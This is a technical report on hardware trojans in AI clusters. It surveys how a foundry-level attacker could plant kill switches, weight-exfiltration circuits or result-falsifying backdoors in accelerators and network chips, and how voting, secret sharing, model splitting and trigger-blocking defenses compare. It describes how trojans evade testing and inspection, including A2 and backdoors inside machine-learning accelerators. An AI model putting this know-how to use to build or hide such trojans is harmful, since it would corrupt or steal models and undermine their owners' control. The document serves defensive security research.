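# Which AI cluster defenses work against which hardware trojans: kill switches, exfiltration and corrupted results

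## Hardware trojans, their payloads and the parts of an AI cluster

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. The altered chip passes its tests and works normally, sometimes for years, until a particular condition triggers the hidden circuit. The chip may then stop working, leak secrets or return wrong answers. Software updates can't remove the change, and Levine's *The Die is Cast*, a 2020 overview of chip security, points out that the only repair is to replace the device.

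Concern about hardware trojans began in the defence sector. *A Real-World Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues) dates their first public discussion to the US Department of Defense in 2005, while *Hardware Trojans* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2011), a literature review for Australia's defence science agency, traces the first speculation about them to the early 1990s. AI clusters are a newer target. A cluster holds thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs that do most of the AI computation, and many share a single design. They are used for training, which sets a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or for inference, which means running the finished model for users. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US,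 warns that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information.

### Trigger and payload

A trojan's trigger is the condition or signal that activates it, and its payload is what it does once active. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, which accompanies a public library of sample trojans, classifies triggers as internal or external. Internal triggers depend on elapsed time or a physical condition such as temperature, while external triggers depend on something a user types or on another component's output. Some trojans have no trigger and are active from the moment the chip has power.

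A rare trigger makes a trojan hard to find by testing, because the chip behaves normally unless the tester happens to produce the right condition. Beaumont and colleagues cite an experiment on a small design in which the trigger required certain keystrokes at certain intervals. Reliably setting it off by testing would have taken on the order of 3 × 10³⁵ years. An accelerator is vastly larger than that design, and its buyer has weeks to test it.

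Always-on trojans evade testing differently. Beaumont and colleagues describe manufacturing changes that make parts of a chip wear out within months or years. When the chip is new, its measurements fall within the normal variation between chips, and factory tests do not check for early ageing.

### Four effects, three payloads

Published taxonomies also classify trojans by the production stage at which someone inserts them and by the part of the chip they occupy. For an owner who already has the chips, the trojan's effect matters more. Trust-Hub lists four effects: a trojan can change the chip's function, degrade its performance, leak information or deny service. These can be grouped into three payloads by what the cluster's owner loses: kill switches, exfiltration and corrupted results.

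The *disable* payload attacks availability by causing denial of service. Its effects range from partial degradation to a kill switch, which shuts the chip down permanently. In a cluster, every accelerator of the same model might halt at once during a training run. The saved checkpoints would be intact, but there would be no working accelerators to load them onto.

The *leak* payload attacks confidentiality by sending secret data to the attacker, which security engineers call exfiltration. For example, a trojan in a network card could hide fragments of a model's weights in the ordinary traffic leaving the building until the attacker has the whole model. The payload could also steal something much smaller, such as an encryption key.

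A trojan that changes a chip's function usually carries the *falsify* payload, which attacks integrity by making the chip return wrong outputs while appearing healthy. An accelerator might add small errors to its arithmetic during training, so that the finished model is worse and nobody can say why. It might also answer correctly unless a certain phrase appears in the input. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes work at the University of Toronto in which flipping one bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. That result did not involve a trojan, but it shows how much damage a very small fault in the right place can do. A careful attacker would aim for something milder, because a collapse to 0.1% is easy to notice. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports on newer research into hardware attacks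 that made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

Degraded performance is not treated as a separate payload here because its consequences vary. A chip that runs slowly or fails early reduces availability for the owner. A chip that ages badly can also produce errors. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) studies a malicious foundry that tampers with the multiplication and addition circuits so that they wear out early. The accelerator passes the designer's tests but later produces errors during inference, so the effect on the owner is falsification, however the taxonomy classifies the trojan.

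The other boundaries between payloads are also imprecise. For example, a circuit that bypasses encryption changes the chip's function, but it harms the owner by exposing a secret. Beaumont and colleagues note that a single trojan could perform any or all of these actions. The three payloads are therefore best understood as three kinds of loss that a defense has to address.

### The foundry-level attacker

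Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send a finished layout, a file that fixes the position of every transistor and wire, to a foundry. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon, and then manufactures the chips. Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) compare the layout to the blueprint of a house, the designer to the architect, and the foundry to construction workers who may want the house to collapse.

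The foundry-level attacker can alter the design at this stage. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) describes seven attack models, which differ in which of three parties the chip's buyer can trust: the suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, the company that puts the design together, and the foundry. This attacker fits Model B, in which only the foundry is untrustworthy. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) makes the same assumption. Under this assumption, the designer is honest and the file that left the design house was clean.

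The foundry's management may also be honest. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue that one person with access to the files is enough to insert a trojan, whether an employee or an intruder who has broken into the foundry's file storage. The normal production line then builds the change into the chips without anyone else's help.

How much such a person can achieve depends on how well they understand the chip. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study the company wrote in 2023 for Germany's Cyberagentur, separates trojans that require reverse engineering of the design from trojans that do not. Anyone can insert the second kind, but its effects are unpredictable and it may never activate. Hensoldt Cyber estimates the effort of building the first kind, a targeted trojan, by scoring how hard the design is to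 read (1 for source code, 3 for a layout, 4 for a finished chip) and dividing by 2 if the attacker works on untrusted premises, where nobody is watching. A foundry employee who edits the layout scores 1.5, and an outside design firm with the source code scores 0.5. For impact, the foundry employee gets 4, the top of the scale. The scores are rough judgments and shouldn't be used for further arithmetic, but it makes sense that a targeted trojan is harder to build at a foundry than at a design office, and just as damaging.

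Researchers usually restrict this attacker so that they have something to test. The 2019 framework considers only added circuitry. Dorschel and colleagues consider only the exchange of one standard cell, a ready-made block of logic, for another from the same library, because they believe "no practical defenses are feasible" against an essentially unrestricted attacker. That conclusion applies to the chip itself. The owner of a cluster has other options, because the chip depends on power, data and network connections that the owner can arrange.

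A foundry prints every wafer of a design with the same masks, so a change to the masks appears in every chip it makes from that design. By contrast, an attacker who intercepts equipment in shipment changes only the machines intercepted. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) mentions the allegation, from the Edward Snowden disclosures, that the US National Security Agency installed backdoors in communications equipment this way. An owner who suspects one such machine can compare it with others and replace it with a spare. After a foundry attack, the other machines give the same wrong answer and the spare has the same trojan. This is common-mode compromise, a single attack that affects all the supposedly independent parts at once, and it undermines most of the ordinary ways of making a data center reliable.

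### What a cluster contains

A trojan's capabilities depend on whether the part of the cluster it sits in handles unencrypted weights and whether that part has a route to the outside world. Cluster designs vary, and the table describes a typical one without special protections.

| Part | Job | Unencrypted weights? | Route to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Does the model's arithmetic | Yes, whenever it computes | Indirect, through the host or network card |
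| Accelerator memory | Holds weights and intermediate results | Usually | None of its own |
| Host processor | Runs the server's software, loads weights from storage | Usually | Through the network card |
| Network card | Moves data in and out of a server | Yes, unless the sender encrypted them | Yes, if its network leads to the outside connection |
| Switch | Passes data between servers or accelerators | Yes, unless the sender encrypted them | Only if its network leads to the outside connection |
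| Management controller | Lets staff restart, update and monitor a server remotely | Normally no | Often, over a separate management network |
| Outside connection (routers, firewalls) | Joins the cluster to the internet or other sites | It should not | Direct |

An owner can keep weights encrypted on disk, but an accelerator has to multiply the actual numbers, so the weights must be decrypted before they reach it or inside it. They often travel to it unencrypted. Smith and Ingram single out PCIe, the standard connection between a host processor and its accelerators, and cite the Hermes attack, in which researchers with physical access to that connection recovered entire neural networks from its unencrypted traffic. A trojan in a chip at either end of the connection could read the same data without the attacker needing physical access.

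Components other than accelerators can also carry the falsify payload. During training, accelerators constantly add up one another's results, and some switches do this addition themselves to save time. These switches need the numbers unencrypted, and a trojan in one can make the sum wrong. Memory can return a different value from the one the chip stored, and a host processor can alter data before an accelerator receives it.

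A leak requires access to secrets and a way to send them out, and in most clusters these are found in different chips. The accelerator holds the weights but has no outside connection, while the border router has an outside connection but should never receive the weights. A network card can have both, which makes it an attractive place for a trojan. Two infected chips could also work together, with an accelerator hiding data in traffic that another chip passes on, and a single attacker could arrange this if one foundry makes both. The opportunity to send data out also depends on the cluster's purpose, since a training cluster can run for long periods almost isolated from outside networks, while an inference cluster has to send out answers continually, and any of them could carry stolen data.

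A trojan can disable a cluster without access to secrets or a way to communicate with the outside. It can stop the computation directly by disabling the accelerators, or it can disable the network switches so that the accelerators still run but can't work together. It can also cut a server's power from the management controller, a small, cheap chip that buyers seldom think about.

### Evidence that such trojans exist

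Laboratory demonstrations have shown that a foundry-made trojan is physically possible. A University of Michigan group manufactured a processor containing a trojan called A2. Later, the TalTech team played a lone rogue engineer at a chip factory. They spent months refining their method, then added four trojans to a finished layout in little more than an hour. In the manufactured chip, all four leaked encryption keys as planned, through variations of a few microwatts in power consumption. But the chip measured only one millimeter on each side, and reading the leak required connecting laboratory instruments to it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a foundry-made trojan in a data-center accelerator.

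Research on trojans in AI hardware has so far concentrated on falsified results. In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a backdoor that resides entirely inside a machine-learning accelerator. Existing defenses against backdoored models assume that the accelerator is trustworthy, so they don't protect against it. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* (2026) went undetected through the whole design process and lowered a model's accuracy on a real circuit board, while speed stayed close to normal. It entered through the design software, which a foundry-level attacker can't reach, but such an attacker would want the same effect at run time.

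Governments have long taken the threat seriously. The 2019 framework reports that the US government had identified untrusted foundries as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. In 2011, Beaumont and colleagues told Australia's defence department that no known countermeasure could guarantee that a system was free of trojans or let it operate safely with them.

The evidence for real attacks is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that manufacturers had added tiny chips to motherboards bound for data centers. Levine considers the events unverifiable but the attack realistic, and *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) notes that the story met with skepticism. Even if the story is true, it describes tampering during assembly, not a change to a chip's design. The other commonly cited example is a Syrian radar system that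 failed to warn of an airstrike, but the claim that a trojan caused the failure is speculation. Hensoldt Cyber knew of no confirmed hardware trojan outside the laboratory. *HAMLOCK* (2025), another study of attacks on AI accelerators, acknowledges that incidents involving such chips have not been widely observed.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry-made trojan in an AI chip. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to find one and announce it. A dormant trojan has no noticeable effects, and Hensoldt Cyber doubts that a company with an infected chip would tell the public. Inspection is also unreliable. Dorschel and colleagues examined electron-microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometers. In every generation, they found pairs of cells that look the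 same but perform different logic, typically a function and its inverse, and the problem was worst at 28 nanometers. Better imaging might distinguish some of these cells, and designers can avoid using them. But today's accelerators are made with far finer processes than 28 nanometers, and close inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can only examine a sample.

However, a foundry could lose its business if customers caught it inserting trojans, so its management has a strong reason to prevent this. The public evidence is not enough to estimate how likely such a compromise is. From here on, this report assumes that the trojan is already in the chips, that the owner does not know which chips have it, and that the cluster has to run on them anyway.

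## Why one defense cannot cover all three payloads

A defense can stop one payload, slow another and have no effect on a third. Its coverage, meaning its effect on a payload, must therefore be judged separately for each one. Five grades are enough to describe coverage.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents | The payload can't have its effect | A switch that carries only encrypted weights, and has no key, can't leak readable weights |
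| Limits | The payload works but does less damage | A cap on outgoing traffic makes a theft of weights take longer |
| Reveals | The owner finds out, perhaps after the damage | Repeating a calculation on another vendor's chip exposes a wrong answer, if that chip is honest |
| Allows recovery | The owner can restore what the payload took away | Saved checkpoints and spare chips of an uninfected design let a training run resume after a kill switch |
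| Does nothing | The payload works as if the defense were absent | The same checkpoints and spare chips, against a leak |

No defense is graded "allows recovery" against stolen weights, because the owner can replace a stolen encryption key but can't undo the copying of a model. Grades also depend on which chips the attacker controls. Taking the majority answer of three chips prevents corruption if the attacker controls only one of them, but does nothing if the attacker controls all three.

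### What the attacker has to achieve

A kill switch succeeds when it disables more chips than the cluster can spare. If a cluster can lose a tenth of its accelerators and still finish its work on time, a kill switch in a twentieth of them does little harm.

To leak a secret such as the model weights, an attacker needs only one compromised chip, or one colluding group of chips, that can read the secret and reach the outside network. The number of healthy chips in the cluster makes no difference.

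Corrupted results have to pass every check the owner applies. If there are no checks, one compromised chip is enough. The kind of check matters as much as the number. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* sits in the circuit for the model's last layer and shifts or swaps the final scores. It leaves the original model and its trained weights untouched, so verifying the model file would not reveal it. One version also counts operations and acts only periodically, so an occasional spot check could miss it.

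### Three vendors, two opposite results

The same purchase can make one of these conditions harder to meet and another easier. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an owner buys accelerators from v = 3 vendors. An attacker compromises each vendor independently with probability p = 5%. With probability q = 2%, the attacker compromises a foundry that all the vendors share, and so reaches every vendor at once. Assume that every vendor's chips hold the model's weights and have some way to send them out.

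To shut down the whole cluster, the attacker must compromise all three vendors, either through the foundry or one by one. The probability is q + (1 − q)pᵛ, or about 2.0%. A leak requires only one compromised vendor, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ᵛ, or about 16%. With a single vendor, both probabilities are 6.9%.

| Vendors | Attacker can disable everything | At least one vendor's chips can leak |
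|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 24.2% |

Nearly all of the 2.0% comes from the shared foundry. Adding a fourth or fifth vendor that uses the same foundry makes a leak more likely and barely reduces the risk of a total shutdown. The middle column may also understate the owner's risk, since a cluster with little spare capacity may not be able to tolerate losing even one vendor's chips.

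The risk of corrupted results depends on how the owner compares them. Suppose chips from all three vendors repeat each calculation and the owner accepts the majority result. The attacker must then compromise two vendors, which has a probability of about 2.7%. If the owner accepts only unanimous results, the attacker must compromise all three, and the probability falls to 2.0%. But any one vendor's chips can then halt the work by returning a different result, so the risk of a shutdown rises to 16%.

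The leak figure depends on every vendor's chips holding the weights. Loading the weights onto only one vendor's chips brings it back down to 6.9%, but the owner then relies on that vendor to run the model.

### Replication against secrecy

In 1991, Trouessin, Deswarte and colleagues argued in *Improvement of Data Processing Security by Means of Fault Tolerance* that the usual techniques for reliability and for secrecy tend to work against each other. Running a computation on several machines protects it from a breakdown, but each extra machine is another place where an intruder can reach confidential data. Keeping the data on one well-guarded machine creates a single point of failure. The same applies to people who share a password. MIT's course notes for *6.033--Computer System Engineering* describe the number of people who know a secret as "a pure trade-off between rate of leakage and probability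 of failure."

Engineers often make replicas different from one another so that a single flaw can't disable them all. Yin, Venkataramani and colleagues point out in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Confidentiality* that this weakens secrecy, because an attacker needs only one replica with an exploitable bug, and a more varied set is more likely to contain one. They were writing about software, but the argument also applies to chips from different vendors.

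Yin and colleagues limit leaks by routing all of the replicas' communication with the outside world through a "privacy firewall". This is a chain of f + 1 machines of which at most f are faulty, so every reply passes through at least one honest machine. Each machine checks that enough replicas agreed on a reply before forwarding it, which stops a lone replica from putting a secret in its answer. A faulty firewall machine could still encode secrets in its choice of which replicas' signatures to attach, so the design removes that choice by merging the signatures into one. A replica could also encode secrets in the timing of its replies, which the design only partly addresses, with measures such as deliberate delays. TrustGuard, a later design, uses a small trusted chip for comparable checks.

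Trouessin and colleagues preferred to change what each machine holds. Their method cuts a program and its data into fragments that reveal little on their own, then scatters copies of each fragment across many processors. With n fragments and r copies of each, it can need n × r processors. It also requires more messages between processors and more work from the programmer.

### SAFER PATH

*SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) combines voting with fragmentation in one machine. It assumes that any processor may contain any trojan and that the trojan may activate at any time. The design places a small amount of trusted logic between the processors and the memory.

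The processors work in banks of three. All three run the same program from a single shared memory, and the trusted logic compares their requests each time they read or write. If at least two requests match, the logic carries them out. If all three differ, it cancels the access and resets the processors. The processors' other outputs also go through a vote. One infected processor in a bank therefore can't alter the program, stop it by failing, or write secrets where the attacker could collect them.

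Voting does nothing about a processor that gives correct answers while leaking data through a side channel, such as its power consumption. For this reason SAFER PATH also splits the work over time:

1. A bank runs a fragment of the program, which can be as short as one instruction.
2. It saves its state to the shared memory and signals that it has finished. The three processors vote on this signal too.
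3. The trusted logic disconnects the bank and connects another, chosen pseudo-randomly.
4. The new bank loads the saved state and continues.

Each processor sees only the code and data that its own bank handled.

The prototype had thirty small processors in ten banks. When the researchers made one processor in a bank misbehave, the program continued correctly every time. It also kept running when they forced one processor to reset. When they made two processors misbehave identically, the error went through, because the logic accepts the majority output even if it is wrong.

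They tested the splitting on the step of AES encryption that expands a 128-bit key into a longer series of keys, switching banks after every 32 bits. No processor held more than 32 bits at a time or saw more than 32 consecutive bits. Against one infected processor per bank, then, voting prevents corruption and shutdown, while splitting only limits a leak. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge that every bank might contain a processor that leaks everything it sees. They suggest that programmers choose the banks themselves, so that the same processors always handle the same parts of a key and no processor gradually collects the rest.

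The frequent switching made the key expansion about 2.3 times slower. Voting alone caused no slowdown, but it uses three processors to do the work of one, and 27 of the 30 processors stand by while one bank runs. The trusted part is small. For all 30 processors it took 1,096 lookup tables (the basic logic elements of the prototype's programmable chip), compared with 2,516 for a single processor. It is also simple and repetitive, which makes trusted manufacture more realistic than for a whole processor. It does not protect against a trojan in the memory.

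The scheme depends on the processors in a bank not sharing a trojan. Beaumont and colleagues propose that independent companies design their own versions of the same processor with different tools, and that separate factories make them. An attacker who compromised every version could still win every vote and collect every fragment. The researchers' prototype used thirty copies of one design on a single chip, so it did not have this variety.

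### A successor with ordinary commercial processors

Custom versions of one processor are hard to obtain. *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2013) adapted the design to commercial processors from unrelated families, such as ARM and x86. These processors run different machine code at different speeds, so the trusted logic can't compare them instruction by instruction. Each processor runs its own compiled version of the program from its own memory. When it needs the shared memory or an output, it places a request in a message box, a small set of registers. The trusted logic waits until every processor has made its request, takes a vote and acts.

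The prototype used three types of processor in four sets of three. Finding the primes below 5,000 took 732 seconds on the slowest processor alone and 1,436 seconds with the message boxes and voting. Each set runs only as fast as its slowest processor. Moving the work between sets added no noticeable time, because the program already kept its state in shared memory. On average, each processor was exposed to one prime in four. The trusted logic was again smaller than one of the larger processors.

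However, this prototype required a unanimous vote. If one processor in the active set reset or made a request out of order, the whole system halted, so a trojan in one chip could shut down the machine, just as one vendor can under the unanimous rule in the example above. Beaumont and colleagues say that resisting such attacks would require other voting rules, which they had not yet built. Their second demonstration, a remote desktop viewer, used voting without splitting, and they concede that an infected processor might leak what the user was viewing.

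Neither design would transfer easily to an AI cluster. An accelerator's fastest memory is in the same package as the chip, so an owner can't insert a voter between them. A cluster could still compare larger units of work, such as the result of a training step, but each accelerator would still have free access to the weights in its memory.

### Secret sharing

SAFER PATH's fragments are real pieces of the secret, so an attacker who gathers enough of them has all of it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) criticizes both Australian designs for only replicating computations, which doesn't protect confidentiality. The paper overlooks SAFER PATH's splitting, but its own machine, Myst, uses a stronger form of splitting. Each chip creates a random share of a cryptographic key, and the chips decrypt or sign messages together without assembling the key. If the key consists of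 k shares on chips from k foundries, and an attacker compromises each foundry independently with probability p, the key is safe with probability 1 − pᵏ.

A designer can also let any k chips out of a group of t do the job. The group then tolerates k − 1 leaking chips and t − k dead ones. These numbers add up to t − 1, so improving protection against leaks weakens protection against a shutdown. In the three-vendor example, requiring all three shares cuts the risk of a leak from 16% to 2.0% but raises the risk of a shutdown from 2.0% to 16%. Requiring any two makes both risks 2.7%, a much better compromise than plain replication.

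Mavroudis and colleagues chose to require every share because they judged that a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks. Adding more groups would not protect Myst against a deliberate shutdown, because every group has the same mix of manufacturers, so a bad supplier's chips would be in all of them. The prototype's 120 smartcard chips, in groups of three, performed 315 decryptions a second, and sharing the key slowed each decryption by less than 1%.

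Secret sharing also works well for storage. *MVP-ORAM* (Vassantlal, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which n servers each hold a copy of the encrypted data and one share of the encryption key. Any t + 1 servers can recover the key, and the paper's own design needs n to be greater than 3t. With ten servers, it can withstand three malicious ones, but a fourth colluding server would expose the key. Even if the key stays secret, the servers can learn from which data users request and how often.

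Yin and colleagues had already identified the limit of secret sharing, which is that a server that can't read its data can't do ordinary work on it. This limit doesn't affect storage servers, which never need to read what they hold, but it does affect accelerators, because they have to compute with the weights.

### A model split across chips that collude

Large models are often too big for one accelerator, so engineers already split them across many. This can look like free protection against leaks, but the engineers choose the split to save memory and time. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, set out what each chip holds under the common methods:

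- In plain data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and works on different training examples. One infected chip can read everything.
- In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip permanently stores only a slice of the weights. Before computing a layer, however, it gathers that layer's complete weights from the other chips, and it discards them afterwards. Over one pass through the model, every chip holds every layer, so a trojan could copy the model piece by piece without an accomplice.
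- In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds only some of the layers.
- Expert parallelism applies to models made up of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Each chip stores only some of the experts, though it may also hold a full copy of the parts that every input uses.

Only the last two keep any single chip from accessing the whole model, and only if the owner doesn't combine them with a method that gathers the missing parts.

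*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) strengthens pipeline parallelism for models that strangers train and run together over the internet. The attacker keeps leaving and rejoining under new names to collect one stage after another. To stop this, neighboring stages regularly agree on a random invertible matrix. One stage multiplies its outgoing weights by the matrix, and the next multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse. The two cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but a stage copied before a change doesn't work with a neighbor copied after it. In simulations with a model of about a billion parameters, changing the matrices every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time. An attacker who combined mismatched stages still needed about 60% of the computation of training from scratch to make them work together.

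That protection depends on the attacker controlling only a small share of the machines and being unable to occupy every stage at once. Long and colleagues state that security weakens if many participants are dishonest. A foundry-level attacker whose trojan is in every accelerator can copy all the stages at the same moment, when the matrices cancel out and the pieces fit together. The chips don't have to communicate with one another, because each can send out its own part and the attacker can assemble the model elsewhere.

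An attacker who has compromised only one of three vendors is easier to resist. The owner could give each vendor's chips a different third of the layers, so that no vendor has the whole model. But the model would then need all three vendors' chips to run, and any one vendor could stop it. Part of a model may also be worth stealing. *Split HE* (2022) reports that, in tests on small image-recognition models, an attacker with 1% of the training samples rebuilt a model split under one earlier design with 98% fidelity. With the paper's own way of splitting the model, fidelity was between 38% and 51%. These results don't predict how well anyone could rebuild a large language model, but they suggest that the choice of which layers to hide matters a great deal.

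Engineers can keep the real weights off every chip by secret-sharing the model itself. This is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate an answer from shares that individually reveal nothing. Trouessin and colleagues warned in 1991 that the overhead of multiplying shares grows quickly, and AI models consist largely of multiplications. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) identifies the nonlinear steps between them as an especially large source of overhead. On small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of roughly 50 to 200 times, even with a single party and no network traffic.

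*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, reports that a system called PUMA took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) to run a language model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. The review found that such methods remain orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. PUMA assumes that its three parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn from what they see, so its guarantee doesn't cover a trojan that falsifies results. The parties must also not collude. If one compromised foundry made the chips for all three, the attacker could collect every share and reconstruct the weights.

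## Keeping the activation signal away from the chips

Keeping every trigger away from the chips would leave kill switches, leaks and false results all dormant, and the owner would not need to know which one the attacker had chosen. Whether this works in practice depends on how the trigger reaches the chip.

### Five kinds of trigger

A trojan made of ordinary digital logic can change state only over time or in response to input data. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an overview of work by Adam Waksman, Simha Sethumadhavan and others, starts from this fact.

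**Elapsed time.** The trojan counts clock cycles. At 1 GHz, a 40-bit counter overflows after about 20 minutes, and each extra bit doubles the wait.

**A data value or sequence.** The trojan activates on one particular value, or on several in a certain order. A specific 128-bit value is so unlikely to appear by chance that only the attacker can set the trojan off.

**A network message** is also a data trigger, but the attacker sends it directly and chooses the moment. It is a separate category because an owner can disconnect the network.

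**The trigger can be a physical condition.** *LATENT* (2025), a paper on trojans in analog circuits, lists voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation as possible triggers. *Remote Activation of Hardware Trojans via a Covert Temperature Channel*, by Dash, Perkins and Gerdes, proposes using heat to carry the attacker's signal. For sensors, *SenTrojan* (2026) recommends testing with sound, light and electromagnetic signals, since any of them might be the trigger.

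Blocking triggers can't stop every leak, because some trojans are always on and need no trigger. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues) describes an earlier trojan of about 100 gates that constantly leaked an encryption key through tiny changes in the chip's power use, spreading each bit of the key over many clock cycles to stay hidden. *Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues) calls always-on trojans trivial to detect during testing, which is true of those that visibly change the chip's output, but a trojan can leak data without doing so.

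### Resetting, scrambling and reordering

Waksman and Sethumadhavan developed a separate method for each kind of digital trigger.

The chip defends against timers by cutting and restoring power to each of its units at short intervals, which erases any count the unit has kept. Testing determines how long the interval can be. If a unit behaves correctly for 10 million clock cycles, a plausible length for one test, any timer in it must need more cycles than that. Cutting the power before the 10 millionth cycle therefore stops the timer from finishing. At 1 GHz, that means a power cut every hundredth of a second.

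Before each power cut, the chip saves the data the unit needs to continue. A trojan could try to hide its count in this data, but that would make the data wrong, and the testers should have noticed. A count in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, would survive. According to the overview, this is impractical in most units because non-volatile memory needs a different design process, which would alert other people working on the chip.

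To block triggers that consist of a single data value, the chip scrambles a unit's inputs so that the attacker's value does not arrive in the expected form. The chip must still be able to recover the correct answer from the unit's output. For a unit that squares a number x, the chip first multiplies x by a random number y. The unit returns (xy)², and the chip divides by y² to get x². Units that only store or move data are easier to protect, because the chip can mix in random bits on the way in and remove them on the way out. A scrambled value has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of accidentally matching a trigger n bits wide. Most units that are too complex to test exhaustively have inputs of 64 bits or more.

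The chip can block a trojan that is activated by a sequence of events by changing their order. The overview's example is a trojan in a memory controller that waits for 50 reads and writes in a fixed order. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to order 50 different requests, so a random order is very unlikely to activate the trojan. Where the order matters to the computation, the chip can insert dummy requests instead.

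The researchers applied these methods to a prototype microcontroller. The methods could protect every unit except the adder, so the researchers used two copies of it. The additions took up less than 8% of the chip's area. The researchers also built a trojan designed to work out the random numbers and undo the scrambling, but its area overhead was 22-fold, far too large to escape notice.

A last layer monitors the units for behavior that should be impossible, such as a decoder putting out more instructions than it received. The system could respond to an alarm by shutting down, which would turn a leak or a false result into an outage. The overview describes denial of service as the worst that can happen if the earlier layers fail. The scheme therefore protects secrets and results better than it protects availability.

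### The foundry acts last

These methods address trojans in the design itself, whether they come from purchased circuit blocks, dishonest employees or corrupted design software. The overview compares hardware security to a game that the last player to move usually wins, so it has a trusted designer add the protective circuits after everyone else has finished.

An attacker at the foundry acts after the trusted designer has finished, and so could disable the scrambling, make its random numbers predictable or connect a trojan where the data is no longer scrambled. The overview acknowledges that a malicious foundry "can ignore everything in the design." *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) makes the same objection to any method that adds detection circuits to a chip, because the manufacturer can alter those circuits too.

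Adding more layers doesn't solve this, because systems made by the same foundry aren't independent. In the overview's calculation, two systems that each have a 90% chance of detecting an attack have a 99% chance between them, but only if they are independent.

In *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, Waksman (2014) tried to extend the protection to cover tampering at the foundry. He added a "beacon," a harmless hidden circuit intertwined with the protective ones. After manufacture, a tester enters a secret key that the foundry never received, and the beacon responds with a recognizable pattern of power use. Waksman also disguises the design so that the foundry can't easily find the beacon and copy it. A correct response is evidence that the protective circuits are still there, but weaker evidence that the foundry has added nothing else, since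 an attacker could leave the beacon alone and put a trojan elsewhere.

### A2, a trojan made at the manufacturing stage

The A2 study, published in 2016, showed that a trojan added at the foundry can be as small as a single gate. Yang and colleagues took the finished layout of a small open-source processor, put a trojan in its empty spaces and had the chip manufactured. The trojan has an analog trigger that builds up electric charge during a certain kind of activity and loses it when the activity stops. Enough activity in a short time activates the payload, which gives an ordinary program full control of the processor.

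Five standard programs, run at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, failed to trigger A2, but a program written to trigger it did so easily. Yang and colleagues estimated that the trigger used half a microwatt or less, while the processor drew about 17 to 24 milliwatts running the standard programs. One established method of finding trojans compares a chip's power use with that of a trusted chip, but its inventors said the trojan had to make up at least 0.01% of the circuit, and A2 is about a tenth of that size.

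In the study's measurements, those programs did not detect A2, and its power use was lost in normal fluctuations. Yang and colleagues argued, but did not test, that A2 could also evade on-chip sensors, timing measurements, visual inspection and split manufacturing, in which a trusted factory adds some of the chip's wiring. They expected a similar trojan to be easier to insert in a large commercial processor and harder to find, although duplicate units might make it less predictable. They recommended monitoring the chip's digital behavior while it runs.

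Later results on inspection are more encouraging. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) reports a test in which an algorithm compared electron-microscope images of chips against design files that researchers had deliberately altered. It found 37 of 40 differences, and the three it missed were all in the 28-nanometer chip. The algorithm also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms.

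Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better method and found all of the original changes. They then used pairs of look-alike cells to design a backdoor for a different processor. Better software therefore helps catch careless substitutions, but not those made by an attacker who knows which cells look alike.

Other researchers have tried to leave the attacker nowhere to connect a trojan. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the *Bomberman* team, surrounds a chip's most sensitive wires with guard wires that reveal tampering. In the team's evaluation, this defeated A2 with about 1% overhead. The designer has to decide in advance which wires are sensitive. This is easier for a processor's security settings than for an accelerator's arithmetic, where an error almost anywhere could corrupt the result.

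*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) puts electromagnetic sensors on the chip to detect a trojan while the chip is running, without a trusted chip for comparison. But the untrusted foundry would also make the sensors.

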